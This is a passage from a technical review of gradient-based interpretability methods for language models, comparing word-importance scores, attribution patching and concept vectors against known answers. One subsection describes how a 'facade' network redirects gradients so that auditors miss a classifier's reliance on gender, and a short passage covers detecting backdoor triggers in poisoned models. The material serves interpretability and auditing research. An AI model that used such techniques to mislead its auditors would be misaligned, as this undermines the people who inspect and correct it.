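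For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decode to "most" and "first", and the input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the text. Finding "most" among the output directions is largely expected, because the matrices have to add up to an activation that predicts "most", and when a matrix has only one strong pair, almost all of its output lies along that pair's output direction.

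The layer-by-layer results are less circular. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* runs the same text through Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only". The early layers give unintelligible tokens. By layer 25 the output directions decode to words such as "bridge", "gateway" and "highway", and some later ones decode to "coast" and "span". None of these words is the prediction, and several are not in the prompt, so the decoding has picked up related associations. The paper presents them as examples and does not measure how often a random matrix would produce lists that look sensible.

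Golden also tried using the matrices to change what models write. He computed a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the activation. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge. He takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic representations, but it is a pilot with one example from each of three models. A simpler explanation is that the experiment may amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector, because a matrix with only a few strong pairs will produce nearly the same output directions from almost any input. Adding such a vector directly and comparing the results would settle the matter.

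Both papers warn that the detached Jacobian changes greatly a short distance from the embeddings it was computed at. Golden doesn't consider this much of a loss, since real text never has inputs between embeddings. That is reasonable for analyzing a single prediction. But to find out what happens when "Oakland" replaces "Marin", he would need a new matrix for the new text, and computing it requires running the model on that text, which already gives the answer.

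## Tests of word-importance scores against known answers

Most researchers who compute gradients at the input embeddings reduce each gradient to a word-importance score and rank the words of a text by these scores, instead of trying to decode the gradients. A ranking contains less information than a decoded direction would, but it is easier to check, because an experimenter can build a model for which they already know the important words.

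### One number per word

A common score is the gradient's length, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. Another is gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if a zero vector replaced the embedding. Unlike the length, which is never negative, the dot product can show whether a word supports the output or counts against it.

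Papers use the name "gradient times input" inconsistently. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) multiply the gradient and input vectors coordinate by coordinate and take the length of the result, which again has no sign.

Here are all three scores for the phrase "dull but charming", with made-up vectors. The output is the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad".

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient length | Dot product | Length of coordinate products |
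|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | (1, −2) | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | −1.5 | 2.06 |
| "but" | (2, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 1 | 1 |
| "charming" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

Each score puts a different word first. The gradient at "but" is long but nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the dot product is small. At "dull", the coordinate products are 0.5 and −2, which partly cancel when added.

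The same disagreements occur with real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any word by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which score to trust.

### Randomised weights

The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2021, and none used a large generative model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that a score that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

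"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, one block at a time starting from the output, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. The plain gradient's heatmap changed substantially. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same heatmap even when the whole network was random. Its heatmaps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without a trained model.

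With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks had been randomised, because multiplying anything by a picture tends to leave the picture recognisable. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero when signs were taken into account. Word scores could have a similar problem, since a word with a long embedding vector can get a large score even when the gradient is random.

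The test has since drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts its basic requirement, but found that both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and that the way Adebayo and colleagues processed signed scores may have skewed some results. The test can give a reason to distrust a score, but passing it isn't enough to show that a ranking is right, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. A score computed from a scrambled copy of the weights would change with every randomisation and still be useless.

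### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tested rankings more directly by making certain words decisive. They added special tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to some of the training texts and set the labels of those texts by one of three rules:

- **Single word.** The presence of "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
- **Word in context.** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
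- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence, on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On new texts containing a shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained without the shortcuts were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label.

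The table gives each score's precision, the percentage of its top-ranked words that are shortcut words. Only the top word counts for single-word shortcuts, and the top two count for the others.

| Texts and shortcut | BERT, length | BERT, gradient times input | LSTM, length | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, single word | 99 | 29 | 95 | 100 |
| Short reviews, word in context | 99 | 58 | 50 | 76 |
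| Short reviews, ordered pair | 100 | 31 | 51 | 92 |
| Long reviews, single word | 99 | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| Long reviews, word in context | 87 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Long reviews, ordered pair | 96 | 50 | 52 | 81 |
| Comments, single word | 99 | 41 | 37 | 100 |
| Comments, word in context | 99 | 43 | 54 | 68 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 100 | 47 | 56 | 88 |

Gradient length is clearly better on BERT, and gradient times input is usually better on the LSTM. Precision also depends on the type of shortcut. On the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision for single words but only 35% for words in context in the long reviews, so testing only single words would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

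Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the gradient's length works as a score on BERT, but not why gradient times input fails. Normalisation may explain the failure. BERT adds a position vector and a text-segment vector to each token's embedding and normalises the sum, which makes the gradient at the sum perpendicular to it. If the input is taken to be the whole sum, gradient times input is therefore close to zero for every word. If the input is only the token's embedding, the score equals minus the gradient's dot product with the sum of the other two vectors, which represent where the word is, not which word it is.

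The same explanation fits another score, the average of the gradient's coordinates. LayerNorm forces those coordinates to add up to zero, so the average contains little besides rounding error. This score's precision on BERT was between 34% and 46%.

For gradient length and gradient times input, differentiating a logit instead of a probability made little difference. Integrated gradients did better on BERT with a mask token as the baseline than with zeros, but still much worse than gradient length. LIME masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the results. With 3,000 copies per text, it scored between 59% and 100% on BERT. Gradient length did about as well or better in every case, using one backward pass.

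These figures come from a single training run of each model. The planted words were new to the vocabulary, so their embeddings may have been unusually short, which would make their gradients longer on BERT. One could test this by inserting the same tokens into texts for a model that had learned no shortcut and checking whether they still rank first.

Security researchers face a similar problem when an attacker has planted the word that decides a model's output. In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a score that combines gradients with attention makes the trigger "tq" stand out in a poisoned film review. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a generative model with a trigger that makes it continue in French, and scores internal features instead of words. It warns that a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing that feature doesn't control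 the backdoor.

### Gradients that someone has redirected

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, asked whether a developer could hide the words a model relies on. They trained a small network, which they call a facade, to give nearly the same output for every text but to have steep gradients at words of their choice. They then merged it with an ordinary BERT classifier by adding their outputs. The classifier determines the merged model's predictions, but the gradients come mostly from the facade. The earlier example of x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) works the same way.

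The merged model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of film reviews, and on 98% of examples in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The next table shows how often the top-ranked word was one the facade targeted, which was either the first word of the text or any stop word (a common word such as "the"). The gradient columns use the absolute value of gradient times input.

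| Task and target | Gradient, before | Gradient, after | Integrated gradients, before | Integrated gradients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first word | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Film reviews, stop words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sentence pairs, first word | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Sentence pairs, stop words | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Question answering, first word | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
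| Question answering, stop words | 12.1% | 40.8% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

The facade mostly failed to distort integrated gradients, presumably because they add up to a difference in output and the facade's output hardly varies. It distorted them more after Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. The first word of a film review then received the highest importance score 47.8% of the time.

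The trick could hide a real bias. A classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians relied heavily on gender, and its gradient scores for pronouns were 15% above the average word's score. In the merged model, which contained the same classifier, the scores for pronouns were 56% below the average.

The redirected gradients still correctly describe how a tiny change to an embedding would affect the merged model. They mislead only someone who uses them to explain the model's prediction. That is a serious problem for an auditor who doesn't trust the developer, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces gradients like these.

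### Fluent edits instead of deletions

When a large language model continues an ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which words its output depends on. Researchers usually test an importance ranking by deleting or masking the top-ranked words and measuring how much the probability of the original output falls. But the remaining text is unnatural, so the probability may fall only because the model handles broken text badly.

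Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how serious this is. They counted an altered film review as abnormal if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original reviews. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, at least 93% of reviews were abnormal after masking, and between 20% and 81% after deletion, depending on which score was used to choose the words. When a second language model filled the gaps with fluent text, between 1% and 11% were abnormal. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, no method of alteration made more than 2.3% abnormal. The objection is therefore much stronger for a general-purpose chat model than for a specialised classifier.

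They then used fluent edits to compare the scores. The second model rewrote the top-ranked 10% of words, then 20%, and so on up to half the text, until the fine-tuned Gemma changed its label. A better ranking should need fewer rewritten words. With the smallest of their three editing models, the average percentages were:

| Score | Short reviews | Long reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
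| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Gradient length performed best on the reviews, as it had on BERT. The normalisation argument can't explain this, because Gemma's residual stream carries the embedding past the first normalisation step. On news topics, no score did much better than random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report that the simpler scores were generally less effective on the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to the systems people use.

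### Jacobian Scopes

All the scores so far depend on a single output number, such as a logit. Liu and colleagues wanted scores for the whole distribution over next tokens as well. Let y be the final activation after normalisation, and J the Jacobian of y with respect to one word's input embedding. Each of their scores is the length of vᵀJ for some direction v, and takes one backward pass:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the unembedding row of a target token as v. This is the gradient length of that token's logit under a new name.
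- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small step in y changes the distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself, so it measures how quickly a word can change the length of y. A longer y with the same direction spreads the logits further apart and makes the model more confident.

Fisher Scope needs a detour because the obvious approach fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is zero when nothing has moved and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the starting point is zero for every word. The divergence grows with the square of the step, at a rate that depends on the matrix

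F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W is the unembedding matrix and p the vector of probabilities. F is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the model's current probabilities, the same matrix that dual steering inverts. Averaged over random small steps in a word's embedding, the divergence is proportional to a sum with one term for each eigenvector of F, and Fisher Scope keeps the term for the largest eigenvalue. Keeping 256 terms improved the results only slightly.

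One weakness of Temperature Scope is that, in the models tested, its scores depend partly on how the model stores its weights. The final normalisation in Llama, Qwen and Gemma is an RMSNorm, which would give every y the same length if it had no learned gains. Multiplying those gains into the unembedding matrix instead would leave every prediction unchanged but make every word's Temperature score zero.

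Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recording the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on distant context, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. The table combines the results for the three percentages, and a more negative number is better.

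| Score | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Length of coordinate products | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope (gradient length) | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
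| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

Across six models and both datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best existing method in 10 of 12 comparisons. Of the other two, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients won the other. The Scopes won by small margins, between 0.03 and 0.16, while the gap between random order and any gradient score was usually much larger. Liu and colleagues picked the best Scope in each comparison using the same passages they tested it on. This slightly favors the Scopes, because there were three of them and only two existing methods. Gradient length and the length of coordinate products each won six of the 12 comparisons between them.

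Fisher and Temperature Scope do this well without being given the correct token, although the test measures only that token's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the words that change the whole distribution are usually the ones the likely predictions depend on.

When the tests were repeated with a padding token in place of the zero vector, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 cases. But the choice of replacement changed some scores considerably. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, Fisher Scope scored −1.67 and integrated gradients −0.69 when zeros replaced the words, compared with −0.80 and −0.81 when padding did. Neither replacement resembles ordinary text, so it is hard to say which result to trust. Repeating the tests with fluent edits would be more convincing.

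Other recent papers also raise doubts about deletion tests. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a model can often write plausible text from memory after the key sentences are deleted, so a small effect from deleting them doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) keeps the expected amount of remaining text equal and finds that its measures reveal different kinds of evidence, some concentrated in a few words and some spread across many.

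*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to both sides of the comparison, arguing that gradients describe much smaller changes than the edits people care about and that masking gives a model inputs unlike those it trained on. The results from Liu and colleagues partly answer the point about gradients, since gradient scores clearly beat random order at predicting the effects of large changes. But the deletion test checks only how the scores rank the words, so a score could rank them well and still be far off about how much each one matters.

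### What a correct ranking leaves out

Even a perfect ranking shows little about what a word means to a model. In the ordered-pairs test, the label depends on whether "#0" or "#1" comes first. On BERT, gradient length almost always ranked these two tokens highest, which is correct, since the label depends on both. But they rank highest in either order, so the ranking doesn't show which label the model will give, or even that the order matters.

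The direction and disposition questions therefore remain unanswered. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the word that most influenced the logit of "truthful" was "deceive". The length of the gradient at "deceive" doesn't show whether the model treats the two words as opposites or merely as words that often occur in the same instructions. Finding out would require changing the vector at "deceive" in a chosen direction and seeing what the model then predicts.

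## Gradient estimates compared with interventions on activations

Activation patching is a standard way to change a vector, such as the one at "deceive", and measure the effect. It overwrites an activation with one that the model computed on another text, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a replacement. We can then compare the measured effect with the gradient estimate.

### Copying one activation into another run

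Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts for GPT-2 Small. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The second has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". The procedure is:

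1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record the output, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and one token position, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the output again. The difference from step 2 is the effect of the patch.

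Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position gives a map of where the relevant information is. In GPT-2 Small, patches in the early layers work only at the second mention of a name. This changes around layers 7 and 8, after which only patches at the last token work.

One can also copy activations from the second prompt into the first, which tests something different. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, copying one of them into the second run changes the answer, but overwriting one in the first run does not, because the other still supplies it. If the model needs both components, copying only one into the second run does not change the answer, but overwriting either one in the first run does.

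### The gradient estimate

Each patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let a be an activation in the run we want to change, a′ its saved replacement, and f the output as a function of that activation. The real effect is f(a′) − f(a). If g is the gradient of f at a, the first-order approximation gives

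f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · g

This is the HotFlip estimate with activations in place of input embeddings. Two forward passes supply every a and a′, and one backward pass supplies every g. Nanda estimates that for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times cheaper than patching every attention head at every position. (Each attention stage has several heads, which move information in parallel.)

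A toy attention head shows when the gradient estimate works. The head divides its attention between two words, and its output is 10 times the first word's share. We patch the head's query vector (q₁, q₂), which determines that share through the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = q₁ + q₂.

| Query before | Query after | Share before | Share after | Gradient | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
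| (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | (1.97, 1.97) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| (−6, 0) | (0, 6) | 0.002 | 0.998 | (0.025, 0.025) | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| (0, 1) | (6, 0) | 0.73 | 0.998 | (1.97, 1.97) | 9.8 | 2.7 |

In the first row the estimate is about 15% too low, which is good enough for most purposes. In the second it is too low by a factor of more than 30, because the head initially gives the first word almost no attention and the curve there is nearly flat. The third row starts on the steep part of the curve and ends on the flat part, so the estimate is far too high. Nanda considers overestimates less harmful. A researcher who actually patches the highest-scoring components will discover the overestimates, but won't check a component whose score is near zero.

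### Where the estimate fails in GPT-2

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the John and Mary task. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, the queries, keys and values inside the heads, and the outputs of most layers. They agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP.

He had expected almost perfect estimates for the residual stream near the end of the model, where little computation remains, but normalisation makes them less accurate. In the earlier example, the final activation is (3, 4) and a token's logit is √2 × h₁/‖h‖. Replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) raises the logit by 0.57, but the gradient estimate is 0.91. Replacing it with (10, 0) also raises the logit by 0.57, since normalisation removes the extra length, but the estimate doubles to 1.81. Patching a single head changes the residual stream much less, so normalisation causes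 less error.

The first MLP in GPT-2 Small works largely as an extension of the embedding table, according to Nanda. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so he sees little reason for the model to behave linearly between them. He also speculates that attribution patching would "work terribly" at the input embeddings, which fits the trouble that Pena and others had there.

Gradient estimates can be worse for larger models of the same family. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, ran 100 pairs of such prompts through eight models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.006, so the estimates were useless.

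### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for components that matter a great deal but get a low estimate. They found two main causes of these low estimates.

The first is saturated attention, as in the second row of the table. Their remedy is to recompute the attention shares exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after. In the toy example, the share rises by 0.995 and the gradient of the output with respect to the share is 10, so the corrected estimate is 9.95, which is exact. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

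The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the real total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

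To deal with this, they compute the estimate repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.0 and the component stands out. This takes one backward pass per layer. In one test on Pythia-12B, it recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

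The combined method, AtP\*, found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives, and plain attribution patching came next. Both did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text than on matched prompts. But Kramár and colleagues scored only the ranking of components and present no evidence about whether the estimated effects are the right size.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

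Integrated gradients are another way to correct for saturation. In the second row of the table, averaging the gradients at five evenly spaced points along the path from (−6, 0) to (0, 6) gives an estimate of 9.8, close to the true value of 10.0.

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the plain gradient estimate to find circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that perform a task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections to choose from. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead blended the input embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions and averaged the gradients. They then kept the connections with high scores, overwrote the others with activations from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit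 preserves all of the performance, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the second prompt.

Across six tasks, the integrated version matched or beat the plain one. The difference was large on a task about categories, where the model should continue "diamonds, and other" with a word like "gems". With 2,000 connections, the plain estimate's circuit recovered about half of the performance, while a version of the integrated method recovered all of it. On subject–verb agreement, the plain estimate produced no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. It missed the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP, where Nanda's estimates were also poor. On the John and Mary task, both versions levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patches exceeded 0.8.

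The averaged gradients' advantage was in the few dozen top-ranked connections, not in overall accuracy. Their correlation with real patching was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than the plain estimate's, but their errors were not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full set of connections slightly less well. On the category task, circuits built from real patches did worse than those built with the integrated method, so a circuit's performance is an imperfect test of how accurately gradients predict individual effects.

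### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes directly, on 14 combinations of model and task. Their error is the average miss on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a second-order correction. If d is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

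g · d + ½ dᵀHd

The extra term accounts for how the gradient changes along d, and requires one more backward pass. It can overshoot, as in the first row of the toy table, where it raises the estimate from 3.9 to 5.7 when the real value is 4.6. Splitting the change into several smaller steps and applying the correction to each one reduces the overshoot.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
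|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

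Across the five models tested on facts, the error was between 42% and 69%, and the corrections barely reduced it. This is discouraging for using gradients to study meaning, because recalling a fact depends on the content of a concept more than choosing between two names does. One reason for the errors may be that factual recall relies heavily on early MLPs, where Nanda expected gradient estimates to be inaccurate. The test is also harsh because it replaces a token with a random one instead of a related word. But the task of naming a later year also used random tokens, and its errors were mostly much smaller.

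Attribution patching can miss an important component even when its average error is modest. One attention head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in gradient estimates to how the whole network after the patched component responds, not to the curvature of the component's own activation function. For MLP neurons, that function's curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature that causes the error, and using it as a correction made the estimates much worse. They count AtP\* among the fixes that address only local curvature, which seems unfair, since AtP\* recomputes the attention shares exactly and they left it out of their comparison.

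Their second-order correction can also flag unreliable estimates. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and distrust the estimate if the ratio is above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this test caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that wrong.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained much better estimates with relevance patching, which multiplies a′ − a by coefficients from a modified backward pass instead of by the gradient. The modified pass treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, as Ali and colleagues do, and does the same for part of each activation function. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimates and the results of real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were also large in the residual stream,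 but smaller for attention outputs. On a grammar task in Pythia-70M, relevance patching with a single backward pass found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

Freezing the divisor makes a gradient worse at predicting small changes, but it can improve predictions for large ones, and a patch is often a large change. When (5, 0) replaces (3, 4), the frozen gradient is about (0.28, 0) and correctly predicts a rise of 0.57, while the true gradient predicts 0.91. The frozen gradient is exact here because both vectors have length 5, so the divisor doesn't change. Kramár and colleagues expect original and patched activations to have similar lengths on average, which would make freezing the divisor a sensible approximation.

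Relevance patching is useful to researchers who want to estimate the effects of patching with little compute, but it gives weaker support for reading meaning from gradients because its coefficients are not true rates of change.

### Finding the place and finding the concept

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) benchmarks interpretability methods on four tasks and five models, and treats two problems separately. One is finding the components and connections that matter for a task. Attribution methods did best at this, along with methods that learn which components to switch off. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this part of the benchmark to compare relevance patching with existing gradient methods on Llama 3.1 models, scoring how closely circuits of different sizes match the full model's behavior.

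The other problem is to find which part of an activation represents a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best at this. It trains on examples of the desired behavior to find directions that can be swapped between runs with the right effect, and the experimenter has to specify the variable in advance. That is far more supervision than gradients need, though gradients do well at finding where a model uses something.

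When a gradient estimate agrees with a real patch, it correctly predicts the effect of replacing one activation with another in a particular context. This is good evidence for Harding's second criterion, Use. But the estimate is a single number and doesn't identify the concept involved, whether names, cities or gems. That label comes from whoever wrote the prompts.

The prompts may not isolate the concept either. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" changes both which name occurs twice and whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. GPT-2 Small uses both facts. To separate them, Nanda suggests a third prompt that begins "When Mary and John" but keeps "John gave". Even then, patching shows that information travels from the name before "gave" to the last token, but not whether that information is "John" or "this name has already occurred". Patching also misses whatever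 the two prompts share, such as how the model predicts that the next word should be a name.

A result on one kind of text doesn't establish what a component does on other kinds. Nanda cites an attention head in a small model that continues repeated text in one part of a circuit and attends to the previous token in another.

### Activations the model would never reach

A critic can object that a patched run is artificial. The copied activation comes from a real text, but the model may never produce it alongside the rest of the second prompt. If so, the model's response might reveal little about how it normally works.

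The objection is strongest when the patch uses an invented vector. Hanna and colleagues note that setting a component's activations to zero can break a model even when the component is unimportant. Kramár and colleagues exclude zeros and averages from their definition of a patch, because there may be no text that produces them. The objection applies more to integrated gradients than to plain attribution patching, because integrated gradients run the model on blends of two texts' embeddings. The plain gradient comes from an ordinary run, but using it to predict a patch's effect still assumes that the model behaves linearly all the way to the patched state.

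Copied activations can also make the model behave unusually. When a patch disables one of the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly compensate. The measured effect is then small, even though the head helped produce the name in the original run. Nanda thinks the gradient's error may be an advantage here, because a linear estimate is likely to identify the head as important anyway.

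How much the objection matters depends on what the patch does to the output. A fall in performance is weak evidence, because damage of any kind can cause one. On the John and Mary task, even a partial recovery can mislead. The logit difference is about as far below zero on the second prompt as it is above zero on the first, so setting all the logits to zero would count as a 50% recovery. But if copying an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", damage is a poor explanation, because a damaged model could have named many other cities. The later layers must be able to use what the activation contains. They may not use it in the same way on ordinary text, and the obvious way to find out is to test more pairs of prompts.

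## Concept directions built from gradients and a few examples

Besides writing contrasting prompts, a researcher can connect a gradient with a named concept, such as "striped" or "female", by collecting examples of the concept or by choosing an output that expresses it, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used examples. Their method tests whether a concept such as stripes matters when an image classifier recognises a class such as zebras:

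1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record one layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute the gradient g of the zebra logit at that layer and take the dot product g · v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which g · v is positive. This is the TCAV score.

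Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious finding that dots matter for zebras.

The method needs little data. Thirty pictures of each concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. Earlier work had found the same link by generating a picture of a dumbbell, which included an arm holding it.

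For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, making the captions more reliable for some networks than for others. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who judged the same networks from heatmaps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

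The TCAV score counts only signs, so it doesn't measure how much a concept matters. A concept that raises the logit slightly in every picture scores 1, while one that raises it a great deal in 90% of them scores 0.9.

Even the sign of g · v can depend on the choice of coordinates. Because v consists of a classifier's weights, it is a readout vector like the gradient, and the dot product of two readout vectors changes when an axis is stretched. Take f = 3x − y again, with a classifier whose boundary is x + y = 0. Then g = (3, −1), v = (1, 1) and g · v = 2. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, the gradient becomes (0.3, −1), the same boundary has v = (0.1, 1), and g · v = −0.97. The TCAV score falls from 1 to 0, although the network's outputs and the classifier's decisions are unchanged. In a layer that computes max(0, x), multiplying a unit's input by 10 produces exactly this stretch, because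 max(0, 10x) = 10 × max(0, x), and the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

A safer choice for v is the average activation on the concept's examples minus the average on the other pictures. This difference is a displacement, so its dot product with the gradient is the same in any coordinates.

### Layers that disagree

A researcher also has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call vectors at two layers consistent if adding the first at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second at the later one. They prove that this is possible only if the layers in between compute a linear map plus a function whose output stays the same when the first vector is added to its input. A trained network is unlikely to do that. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they searched directly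 for a later vector to match the earlier one for "striped", but a difference always remained.

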